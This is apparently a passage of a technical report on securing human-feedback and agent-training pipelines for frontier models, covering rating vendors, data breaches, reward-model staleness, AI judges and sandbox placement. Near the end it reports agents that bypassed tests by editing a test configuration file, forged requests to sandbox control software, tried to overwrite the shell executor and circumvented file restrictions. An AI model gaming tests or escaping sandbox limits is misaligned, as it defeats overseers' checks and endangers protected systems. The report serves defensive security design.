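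Feedback is collected in batches because updating a large model takes a lot of computation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) models the loop as a long series of questions to raters between updates, instead of an update after every answer. Batching suits an isolated cluster because data can cross the boundary slowly or on a schedule. Sending the example batch's 800 MB of outputs at a steady rate over a week would take only 1.3 kilobytes per second, or a courier could carry them out on a disk each week.

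### Conversations need answers within seconds

The weekly cycle applies to training, but some rating work includes a much faster loop. The raters at Anthropic wrote a message to the model, received two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Each new reply depended on the rater's previous choice and next message, so the developer couldn't generate it in advance.

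The rater therefore needs a live connection to a running copy of the model, which the SL5 draft rules out for anyone beyond the outer boundary. The data coming back is also much less restricted, because the rater can type anything and the model reads it. A guard that admits only A or B would block the conversation.

Even modest delays can frustrate raters. For part of their project, Bai and colleagues usually generated 16 candidate replies and used a reward model to select among them. Raters complained that this was slow, and the team raised their pay to compensate. If every reply had to wait for a human reviewer, a conversation that now takes minutes could take days.

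Unlike a fixed file of answers, a conversation lets raters ask follow-up questions and probe for harmful behaviour by adapting to what the model has just said. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 comparisons from adversarial conversations, in which raters deliberately chose the more harmful reply to push the model further.

### Four kinds of vendor work

Ranking and conversation both depend on the new model's outputs, but vendors also sell work that does not. One example is a demonstration, an answer that a person writes from scratch for the model to imitate. Vendors can also write whole tasks, each with a scoring rule. The rule may be a program or a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should contain).

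| Work | What must leave | What comes back | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking outputs | Prompts and the new model's outputs | A choice or ranking, often a few bits | Days |
| Live conversation | The new model's replies, one turn at a time | Choices and free text | Seconds per reply |
| Writing demonstrations | Instructions, and perhaps prompts | Complete answers | Weeks |
| Writing tasks with scoring rules | A description of what the developer wants | Tasks, software and rubrics | Weeks or months |

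Demonstrations take up very little space. For InstructGPT, labelers and customers supplied about 14,400 prompts, including those that OpenAI held back for validation. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for labeler prompts and 88 for customer prompts, which comes to about 2.5 MB in total. They enter the cluster rather than leave it, so they don't count toward the outbound cap.

A full training task is larger and more complicated. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a ChinaTalk article about the companies that sell these tasks, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks. The vendor builds an imitation of PowerPoint, hires consultants or designers to write a rubric, and delivers both. The model practises in the imitation, and its attempts are rewarded according to the rubric. For coding tasks, vendors buy companies' private code, including old bugs and engineers'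 fixes. The developer can give the model the code as it was before a fix and test the model's repair. Such a delivery is an environment in the agent-training sense, and once it is inside the cluster, the vendor does not need to see any of the model's attempts.

Some jobs fall between these categories. Llama 3's raters often edited the better of two outputs, or told the model how to improve it, which gave Meta three ranked versions. The result resembles a demonstration, but the rater had to see the model's output first. To check whether a task is too easy, task writers also need to know how a model performs on it. They could test the task on a public model, or the developer could run it inside the cluster and report only the success rate, which takes a few bytes.

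Developers now publish less about the balance between these kinds of work. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Meta gave the number of comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 4, in 2025, the survey found only a vague statement that Meta had used classifiers to select high-quality prompts and responses. The survey also quotes Meta as saying that most of its training data for Llama 3 was "model-generated", so models had taken over part of the work from people by 2024.

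Most public information about 2026 comes from reporting on vendors, and it suggests a move towards expert work. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors for AI companies. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). But buying tasks has not replaced the rating of live outputs. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an account of the contractors' working lives, describes people who write complex prompts, grade outputs and evaluate a model's reasoning, often under tight time limits. If that reasoning comes from an unreleased model, the vendor receives some of the most useful text a competitor could train on. The heavy traffic on Anthropic's feedback platforms also suggests that the outward flow remains large, even if tasks and rubrics account for a growing share of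 spending.

### What vendors have exposed

Two incidents show how this material can leak after it leaves the developer's control. In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, containing internal instructions, training data and project materials. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects.

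Some of the documents were also editable, so a stranger could have changed the labels by changing the instructions that raters followed. Instruction manuals are a risk even when a developer buys only demonstrations or tasks and keeps its model's outputs inside the cluster, because the manuals describe what the developer is trying to teach its model.

The March 2026 breach at Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services and that developers download millions of times a day. The code collected login credentials until it was discovered and removed within hours. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to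 4 TB of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

If the 4 TB claim is accurate, the stolen data was 5,000 times the size of the example batch, although recorded interviews may make up much of it. An outbound cap at the developer's own data center would not have slowed this theft, because the data was already elsewhere.

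It is still unclear how much of the stolen data belonged to clients. Nolan says the exposure of client data sets and secret projects is unconfirmed, and Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, says nobody knows exactly what leaked. He notes that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor pays its contractors every day. The harm to contractors is better documented. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports at least seven class-action lawsuits and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. A screenshot taken while a contractor was working could also show the prompt and the model's answers, so deleting the rating records would not necessarily remove every copy.

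After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In July, Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from AI model developers. Those figures come from 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The summary also reports that Meta had not resumed its work with Mercor. The other developers may have concluded that little of their data was exposed, or may have had no good alternative supplier.

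A vendor can also serve competing clients without a breach. ChinaTalk identified at least nine American data companies that sell to Chinese AI developers, and put the trade at roughly half a billion dollars. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cautions that this estimate covers all data labelling and gives no separate figure for environments. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for such sales, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Selling a newly written task to a second client does not pass on the first client's model outputs, but the task's writers may have learned what a good task looks like from the first client's manuals.

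## Four ways to keep human feedback inside or make it smaller

A developer who does not want a vendor to hold an unreleased model's answers has four options, which it can combine. It can bring the raters inside the secured network, send answers out only in reviewed batches, have outsiders rate a different model, or have a model inside the weight enclave do most of the rating.

| | Who judges | What leaves the secured network | Main weakness |
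|---|---|---|---|
| Raters inside | Vetted staff | Nothing | Many experts would not take the job |
| Reviewed batches | Outside raters | The new model's outputs, on a disk | A vendor still holds the outputs |
| Ratings of another model | Outside raters | Nothing from the protected model | The labels may not fit a stronger model |
| AI feedback | A model in the enclave | Nothing | Nobody notices the judge's errors unless people check |

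### Vetted raters inside the secured network

In the first option, raters work at screens on the secured network. The model's outputs cross only the inner boundary to reach them, so no vendor sees the text. Raters can also converse with the model live.

The raters need a secure place to work. Thiergart and colleagues require every screen with access to the network to be in a Red Zone, a hardened area modelled on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. It has interlocking doors, almost no windows, and no phones or other wireless devices. A Red Zone can be in a city office, so raters don't have to live near the data center.

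The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people who look after the weights. All staff fill in a long background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. Screening for SenL-4 and SenL-5 also includes interviews with the person and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but anyone else must have a SenL-5 holder with them continuously. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

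The developer could clear every rater to SenL-5, but this would greatly increase the number of people with the company's highest level of trust. Escorting raters with lower clearance is probably more sensible.

The number of raters depends mainly on how long a comparison takes. In the reference case, the two outputs come to about 1,500 words, which take six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Allowing another four minutes to check facts and fill in the form, the total is:

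1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours

If each rater spends 1,500 hours a year on rating, the developer needs 111 raters for a year. Finishing in ten weeks would take 556 raters working 30 hours a week. At an assumed $60 an hour, the rating costs about $10 million, not counting the building, vetting and escorts. Difficult technical answers might take 30 minutes per comparison, which would triple the staff and the cost.

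The draft does not specify how many people one SenL-5 holder may escort. If two holders can supervise a room of 20 raters, 111 raters would need six rooms and 12 escorts.

A team of this size is much smaller than the 50,000 people who have used Anthropic's feedback platforms, but many of those people probably contributed only occasionally. They produced 133 million exchanges in eleven months, an average of about 2,700 per person. At one minute per exchange, roughly 1,600 full-time raters could have handled all of them. That is still a lot of people to vet, though many companies employ at least as many.

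Recruiting experts would be harder than finding enough general raters. A hospital doctor might be willing to rate medical answers at home two evenings a week, but not to travel to a windowless room and leave their phone outside. At SenL-3 and above, staff must also accept restrictions on other jobs and report foreign contacts. If raters need that level, most practising doctors, lawyers and engineers would be difficult to employ part-time. Some specialists are useful for only a few hours a year, which hardly justifies the vetting. They could come in as escorted visitors, or write rubrics outside without seeing the model's answers.

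Languages pose a similar problem. Many of the best raters for Swahili or Vietnamese live outside the United States, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices to an equivalent standard. They also question whether the necessary employee monitoring is feasible under state law in California and Illinois. A developer that relies only on vetted staff could therefore end up with a narrow group of raters and a model that suits their tastes.

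### Reviewed batches

The second option keeps the outside raters but replaces the continuous exchange with scheduled transfers. At the start of each round, the developer freezes a copy of the current model, has it answer the chosen prompts, and sends the reviewed outputs to the vendor on an encrypted disk.

The labels come back through the staging area for outside data. After screening, an inward-pointing data diode could carry them into the secured network. If the developer reads the draft's ban on external connections strictly, another disk could carry them instead. The files are so small that the choice makes little difference to speed.

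The outbound review is much more work. Reading every word takes six of the ten minutes assumed for rating each comparison, so a full human review of a weekly batch of 100,000 comparisons would take about 10,000 hours. Software would have to check most of the text while people read a sample. The developer can also sort outputs by sensitivity, sending answers to everyday questions to the vendor and keeping more sensitive ones, such as answers about AI research, for vetted raters inside.

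Meta's weekly rounds for Llama 2 show why this schedule can work. Up to the fourth of Llama 2's five main versions, Meta relied on rejection sampling. The latest model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and Meta trained the model on the selected answers. Meta needed new human labels only to update the reward model between rounds, so extra days for review and transport would simply have made each round longer.

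Sending material in batches lets the developer decide what to release and when, but a breach at the vendor would still expose every batch the vendor had kept. Batching also makes live conversation impossible.

### How labels go stale between batches

Longer intervals between batches make staleness worse. In the *Llama 2* paper, Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not exposed to the latest model's outputs.

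In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied this problem without paying for human labels by using a large reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller reward model to imitate the large one's judgements, then trained a language model to score well with the smaller one. Because the large model could score any answer at any time, they could follow both scores throughout training. The gap between the two scores widened, as Bai and colleagues had also seen. Researchers call this overoptimization.

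In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why collecting more labels on the old model's outputs does not solve this. A reward model cannot match human preferences perfectly on every answer, so training finds the best overall fit for the answers in its data. Even with unlimited data from the old model, that fit is generally not the best one for the new model's answers.

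Their remedy is to give more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the model writes now. For a pair of answers A and B, the weight is

w = (P_new(A) × P_new(B)) / (P_old(A) × P_old(B))

where P is the probability that each version of the model would write that answer. If the new version is three times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The calculation needs no new answers or labels. It does need both versions of the model, so it has to run in the enclave, but nothing leaves. Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues do it after a fixed number of updates. They report that the method did significantly better than standard ones on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

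Long answers make the weights unstable. If each token in a 1,000-token answer becomes just 1% more likely, the probability of the whole answer rises about 21,000-fold, so a few comparisons can dominate the training. Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 reduces this instability. A power of 0.1 would reduce 21,000 to 2.7, but it would undo much of the correction. Reweighting can probably lengthen the time between batches, but it cannot supply judgements about kinds of answers that the old model almost never wrote.

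The answers used to train the language model itself can also become stale. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training keeps generating new ones with the current model. Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found a clear advantage for online training. The study tested whether the fixed data covered too few cases or was of poor quality, but neither explained the gap on its own. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers was preferable but worse at writing good answers.

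Later work suggests that occasional updates provide most of the benefit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the answers. The model solved 47.4% of the problems in a standard maths test before training and 53.7% after offline training. Updating the copy every 100 training steps raised the score to 58.9%, about the same as updating it at every step.

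The gap was larger on everyday instructions. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate was 27.3% before training and 53.2% after offline training. It reached 81.6% with an update every ten steps and 83.1% with an update at every step.

These results do not show that a weekly batch of human labels is as good as continuous rating, because people did not label the new answers in either experiment. A fixed reward model scored the answers to instructions, and a program checked the maths. The instruction training ran for 1,500 steps, so refreshing every ten steps meant 150 refreshes. If each had required a weekly batch from a vendor, the run would have taken almost three years.

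A developer should therefore treat the two kinds of staleness separately. The enclave can refresh the answers as often as the training requires, and only the reward model needs new labels from people. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that comparisons based on the current model expose ranking mistakes that a fixed set can hide, which is a reason to keep collecting those labels.

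### Ratings of a weaker or already released model

In the third option, the vendor rates answers from a public model, or from one the developer has already released, and the developer brings the results inside. No text from the protected model leaves the cluster. Rivals can already query a released model, so its answers reveal much less. The developer can run this loop at full speed, including live conversations, with no cap or review. The prompts still need some care, because they can show where the new model is weak.

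The developer can bring in the results either by training a reward model outside and carrying in the finished file, or by carrying in the labelled answers and training the reward model in the enclave. The labelled answers take up more space, about 8 GB in the reference case, but they all flow inward.

Training the reward model inside the enclave is usually the better choice. Meta started its reward models from versions of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. The team warned that a reward model without that knowledge might favour hallucinations (made-up facts) because it could not recognise them. For example, a reward model built from a weaker system could favour a stronger model's false answer about a rare drug interaction. If the developer builds the reward model from the protected model instead, the reward model also has to stay in the enclave.

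Whether the labels transfer is less certain. Meta tested two publicly available reward models on comparisons of Llama 2's outputs. On helpfulness, the public models matched the human choice 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, slightly better than chance, while Meta's own helpfulness model did so 63.2% of the time. On safety, one of the public models did worse than chance, at 43.8%. Both did much better on some other data sets, with top scores of about 76% and 72%.

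This is only indirect evidence against transfer. The outside models also differed from Meta's in design and training data, so the gap does not show how much of the loss came from rating the wrong model's answers. Meta found no harm from mixing public comparisons with its own, and thought the public ones might make the reward model harder to exploit.

The instruction experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues is more encouraging. They achieved the improvement from 27.3% to 83.1% with a published reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and collected no human labels on the new model's answers. But the model they trained was small, and another AI model judged the result. The experiment does not show that ratings of a released model can guide a far more capable one.

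Unlabelled outputs from the new model can help adapt the reward model to it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains the reward model on the old comparisons while making its internal representations of old and new outputs more alike. The developer can generate the new outputs in the enclave without showing them to anyone. In an experiment on when a model should comply with a request or refuse it, repeated adaptation sped up training and produced a model that did better on a separate test. Unlike most preference questions, that task has a clear right answer.

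The main weakness of this option is that outsiders rate only the older model, so they cannot report failures that appear only in the new one. A stronger model may write a persuasive proof with a subtle error, or find a way to please raters that the older model never found. A developer can at least measure the problem by asking vetted raters to compare around 1,000 pairs of the new model's answers and checking how often the reward model agrees with them. Meta held back around 1,000 comparisons from each of its batches as a test set.

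### AI feedback inside the enclave

The fourth option is to use a model as the judge. Anthropic introduced an early version, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to decide which of two answers was less harmful. Anthropic then trained the reward model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

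Many developers now use more detailed instructions. A rubric for the question about a medicine's side effects might award two points for naming the common ones and two for explaining when to see a doctor, and deduct three for inventing a side effect. A model checks the answer against each item, and a program adds up the points.

If the judge runs in the enclave, no outputs have to cross even the inner boundary. The cost is also low. For each comparison in the reference case, the judge reads about 2,200 tokens and might write 500 tokens of reasoning, so a million comparisons would take 2.7 billion tokens. RAND's upper limit for running older models was half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the total would be $13,500, compared with about $10 million for vetted raters. A newer judge that cost 50 times as much would still be far cheaper than the raters.

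The judge's accuracy is harder to establish. Meta asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two Llama 2 outputs, and it agreed with the human rater 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so a developer could probably achieve higher agreement now.

Agreement rates also depend heavily on how close the two answers in each pair are in quality. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with raters 80.7% of the time when the raters considered one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A single agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the answers were.

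Model judges also have known biases. They tend to rate longer answers higher, which developers can correct for. Their choice can change when the same two answers appear in the opposite order, so developers can run each pair in both orders. Judges may also give higher ratings to text that resembles their own. To address this, developers can add a judge from a different model family, such as an openly available model copied into the secured network.

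Judges differ in strictness too. The best model in the instruction experiment won 83.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when one version of GPT-4 was the judge, but only a little over 60% when GPT-4o was. The two judges still broadly agreed on which training methods worked best. Training mostly depends on the judge ranking answers correctly, so a consistently strict judge may do little harm. Differences in strictness would be a bigger problem for a developer who releases a model once it reaches a fixed score.

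A judge also has to remain accurate while another model is trained to get high scores from it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers could check all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the judge was not given.

Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy. If the model had learned to fool the judge, the reward should have risen above the accuracy. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the judge scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time. Answers grew longer during training, but the extra length did not raise their reward.

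This is good evidence that overoptimization isn't inevitable, at least in a short run with a small model. But all the questions had known answers, so the experiment does not show whether a judge can stay accurate about tone, tact or harm, where there is no answer key and human feedback matters most.

### Choosing which comparisons to send

All four options become easier if the developer needs fewer human labels. Halving the million comparisons in the reference case would cut the outgoing text from 8 GB to 4 GB and the in-house team from 111 raters to about 56.

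Dropping pairs with an obvious winner loses little information. If the reward model already predicts the rater's choice with 95% confidence, the label carries only 0.29 bits on average, about a third as much as in the earlier side-effects example.

But simply choosing the most uncertain pairs does not work well. The reward model may be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar examples, in which case a label helps, or because the answers are equally good and people would choose almost at random. One way to separate these cases is to train several reward models on different parts of the data and send out the pairs on which they confidently disagree. The whole selection can run in the enclave, on outputs nobody has seen yet.

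*Reviving The Classics* (2025) tested eight methods of choosing which comparisons to label, using three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's own methods worked better when the labels arrived in small, frequent batches than in large ones, and results were generally more stable. A likely reason is that each batch of labels changes what the reward model still needs to learn. Many of the pairs in a single batch of 100,000 may teach it the same thing.

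This favours raters inside the secured network, who can return labels within minutes so that the developer can use them to choose the next pairs. A developer who sends out a disk once a week would probably see a smaller saving, and would have to spread each batch over different topics and kinds of uncertainty.

### What people still have to judge

One objection to AI feedback is that it removes the people whose preferences the training is supposed to reflect. If the same model writes and judges the answers, a false claim about a drug can go unnoticed, and training may then make that claim more common.

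People therefore still need to write the principles and rubrics and decide how to weigh conflicting aims, such as helpfulness and caution. They should also judge contested or potentially harmful answers, and any behaviour that the rubric's writers did not anticipate. Someone also has to check that the highest-scoring answers are actually good.

Checking the judge takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the judge agrees with people, to within a margin of error e. For a random sample and 95% confidence, the number of comparisons needed is

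n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected agreement rate. With p at 73%, close to the agreement between InstructGPT's raters, a margin of 3 percentage points takes about 840 comparisons. A separate estimate for each of ten subjects, such as medicine and law, would take 8,400.

Detecting a change between rounds takes somewhat more comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 73% to 68%, the developer needs about 1,300 comparisons per round. At ten minutes each, these would take seven or eight vetted raters one week to complete, and the outputs would total about 10 MB. The developer could do this entirely inside the secured network, even if it could never staff the full million comparisons there.

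At least two people should rate each pair in the audit, so that the developer can check whether the judge agrees with a person as often as a second person does. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only slightly more than 70% of the time, so a judge that agrees with a rater 70% of the time may be doing almost as well as a second person would. The developer also has to keep the audit labels out of the judge's training data, or they will no longer provide an independent check.

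Detecting rare failures takes larger samples. If people review 3,000 random answers and find no dangerous ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A training run with 10 million answers could still contain almost 10,000 dangerous ones.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find answers that exploit the judge, since these may be rare at first. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends looking for answers with an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks, and tracking changes in the scores and disagreement between verifiers. It also recommends testing the trained model with measures other than the reward used in training. Rubrics, prompts and scoring thresholds affect the reward, so the developer should keep a record of each version. If an audit finds a bad answer with a high score,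 the developer can trace the score to the rubric that produced it and look for other answers that benefited from the same mistake.

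## Agent training step by step, and where the sandbox can stand

Human ratings can take a week to come back, but an agent in training usually needs the result of each command within seconds. A training run may involve millions of attempts with dozens of actions each. However, these results come from computers, so the developer can choose where to put the machines that produce them.

### One attempt at a coding task

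Suppose the model has to fix a software library that treats 29 February as an invalid date. As in the reference case, it generates 10,000 tokens over 20 steps, and 1,000 of those tokens are commands. The model runs in the weight enclave, and the sandbox is in the secured network.

1. The bug report, instructions and a list of tools enter the enclave.
2. The model reasons about the problem in about 450 tokens.
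3. It outputs a tool call of about 50 tokens, such as a command that searches the code for the word "leap".
4. The sandbox executes the command and returns an observation, in this case the matching lines.
5. The model reads the observation and begins the next step. It opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests and reads the errors, until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit.
6. A grader scores the result.
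7. A trainer uses the score to update the weights.

Amazon grades the model's work in a fresh sandbox. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's software extracts the model's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there. The software leaves out changes to test configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

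| Message | Route | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Secured network to enclave | Inner, inward |
| Reasoning | Stays in the enclave | None |
| Tool call | Enclave to sandbox | Inner, outward |
| Observation | Sandbox to enclave | Inner, inward |
| Finished patch | Sandbox to grader | None |
| Score | Grader to enclave | Inner, inward |
| Updated weights | Trainer to the servers that run the model | None |

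Amazon's runs make eight attempts at each task and compare them using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how well it did relative to the others:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two attempts pass with a score of 1 and six fail with a score of 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing attempts have an advantage of +1.73, and the failing ones −0.58. The trainer makes the tokens the model generated in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. It does not train on the observations, because the model didn't write them. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, even though the commands from those attempts used part of the outbound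 cap.

The trainer therefore needs the exact reasoning and commands, which are already in the enclave. The only things it needs from outside are the observations and one score per attempt.

The time available for each step varies. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on a training method, allows a coding attempt up to 300 turns and 3,600 seconds, so an attempt that used every turn would average at most 12 seconds per turn. At DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, the median sandbox lasts 15 to 17 minutes. A 16-minute attempt with 20 steps averages 48 seconds per step. If a person took one minute to approve each command, that attempt would last 36 minutes. At 20 steps each, the 10 million attempts in the reference case would need 200 million approvals.

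### The machines behind a training run

Large training runs use separate groups of machines to run the model, update it and execute its commands. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system, which processed more than 80 million attempts across twelve production jobs. The average of almost 7 million per job is not far below the reference case. The system had up to 8,576 GPUs for running the model and 1,920 for training it.

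These groups work at the same time. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) explains that GPUs would otherwise sit idle while short attempts wait for long ones to finish. The trainer starts on completed attempts while others continue, so some of its data comes from a slightly older version of the model. *MintAct* (2026) covers a model that operates software by looking at the screen. Its training system limits how outdated the data gets by copying the new weights to the inference servers (the machines that run the model) after a fixed number of training steps.

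Each of these copies would be 1 TB in the reference case, far too large to send out under any useful outbound cap. The trainer and inference servers therefore have to share an enclave, and the SL5 draft confines each enclave to one building. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative way to train across several sites by exchanging gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) once a day on physical media.

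The sandboxes don't need the weights, and most run on ordinary processors. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit of about 160 servers that runs around 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs, and later ran up to 11,858 at once.

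So many sandboxes fit on so few servers because the sandboxes are mostly idle. In a sample of Amazon's runs, they spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action. A command that does nothing took a median of 2 milliseconds to go to the sandbox and back. For three of their four training campaigns, Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs.

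These figures also give a rough estimate of outbound traffic. If each of DeepSeek's 3 million daily sandboxes handled one attempt with 4 kilobytes (KB) of commands, as in the reference case, about 12 GB would leave each day. The flow would be uneven. With a typical lifetime of 16.5 minutes, around 34,000 sandboxes would be open on average, less than a tenth of the peak. The true average is higher because some sandboxes last for hours, but the reference case's cap of three times the average rate may still be too low unless the developer staggers the start of large jobs.

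### A sandbox in the weight enclave

Putting the sandbox in the enclave would reduce the outbound traffic to zero. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this approach for systems that exchange a lot of data with the model, because it leaves the cap free for other uses.

But the rule that only tested and signed code may run in an enclave excludes an agent's sandbox, because the model writes each command moments before the sandbox executes it, which leaves no time to test and sign it. The draft also prohibits interactive coding environments in an enclave, and a sandbox is one, though its user is a model instead of a person.

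Requiring a signature only for the interpreter, the program that executes the model's scripts, would defeat the purpose of the rule, since a signed interpreter can execute almost any program. A developer might argue that the scripts are just data, but the NIST control on which the draft builds lists scripts among the kinds of software that an organisation can authorise individually.

DeepSeek's experience shows why the rule matters. Huang and colleagues report that agents looking for answers to their tasks sent forged requests to the sandbox's control software and tried to overwrite the program that executes shell commands. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction with an obscure disk operation, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Another agent crashed the operating system's kernel just by searching every file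 on the machine for some text. Huang and colleagues don't report that any of these agents went after model weights, but in an enclave the same behaviour would take place on the network that holds those weights.

Some tools can still go in the enclave. A calculator or a search program for stored documents is fixed software that the developer can test and sign, and the model supplies only a sum or a search phrase. The same is true of simple graders. *Relax* (2026) describes a training system whose loop includes scoring rules that check an answer or its format. Training on maths problems with known answers may therefore need no outbound traffic. A grader that runs a project's tests has to stay outside the enclave, like the sandbox, because it executes the model's patch.

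### A sandbox in the secured network

The draft solves this by running unreviewed code on confined machines inside the secured network. These machines may be physical or virtual and have limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of models that write and run their own research experiments, but agent training needs such machines too. When the agent's code runs there, each training step crosses only the inner boundary.

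DeepSeek already uses a similar separation, with its trusted GPU servers and its sandboxes on isolated networks. A gateway is the only permitted path between them. Every request to create a sandbox or run a command goes through this gateway, which makes it a natural place for an outbound cap. The main difference from the SL5 design is that DeepSeek's sandboxes may connect to outside networks, though the training software gives each task a list of permitted destinations.

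The sandboxes also need strong confinement, because the secured network contains researchers' computers and other experiments. Amazon's experience shows that confinement can easily fail without anyone noticing. In one check, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. In another, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside other sandboxes. Amazon has since fixed both problems. An air gap would have made the first problem much less serious but would not have helped with the second.

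The type of sandbox matters too. Amazon uses containers, which share an operating-system kernel with other containers on the same machine. Yan and colleagues do not claim that these containers protect against a malicious one running alongside them. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which adds another barrier and is closer to what the draft describes.

DeepSeek sends some new sandboxes to cloud machines when its own servers are more than 80% busy, but a developer with an air-gapped network can't rent extra machines when demand peaks. It would have to own enough servers for the peak or let some attempts wait. Buying more servers is probably the better choice, because at Amazon's costs, doubling the number of sandboxes would add at most 4% of the cost of the GPUs.

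Filling the sandboxes is a bigger job, because all outside software in the SL5 design has to come in through the staging area, and the software environments that DeepSeek used in a single week took up more than 130 TB. Some tasks also depend on a live connection. When Amazon blocked outbound traffic, 11 of 500 known correct solutions to coding tasks received a different verdict. A developer who doesn't check for this may penalise the model for correct work.

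### A sandbox at an outside provider

Hosted sandboxes save a developer from running thousands of machines, and Amazon's team started with an Amazon cloud service. The service offered only one size of sandbox, did not accept custom software environments, and by default allowed 1,000 sessions at a time, while one later campaign needed 1,728. The team obtained higher limits on some requests, but when many attempts finished together, the service could not handle all the requests to close sandboxes, and some attempts timed out. Amazon then built its own system on the training cluster. Other hosted services may have fewer restrictions.

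With no network link across the outer boundary, each command to an outside provider would have to leave on one disk and each observation come back on another. At one round trip a day, the 20-step date fix would take 20 days. Disks could work for tasks in which the model writes a complete program and receives a single score, but there is little reason to use them when running sandboxes inside takes so few resources.

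A provider would also receive every command and piece of code that an unreleased model writes, much as a rating vendor receives the model's answers. This matters less for models that don't need SL5 protection. For example, *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes training a model with a public hub of environments and a sandbox service, but anyone can download that model's weights, so there is no need to steal them.

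### Sending less out of the enclave

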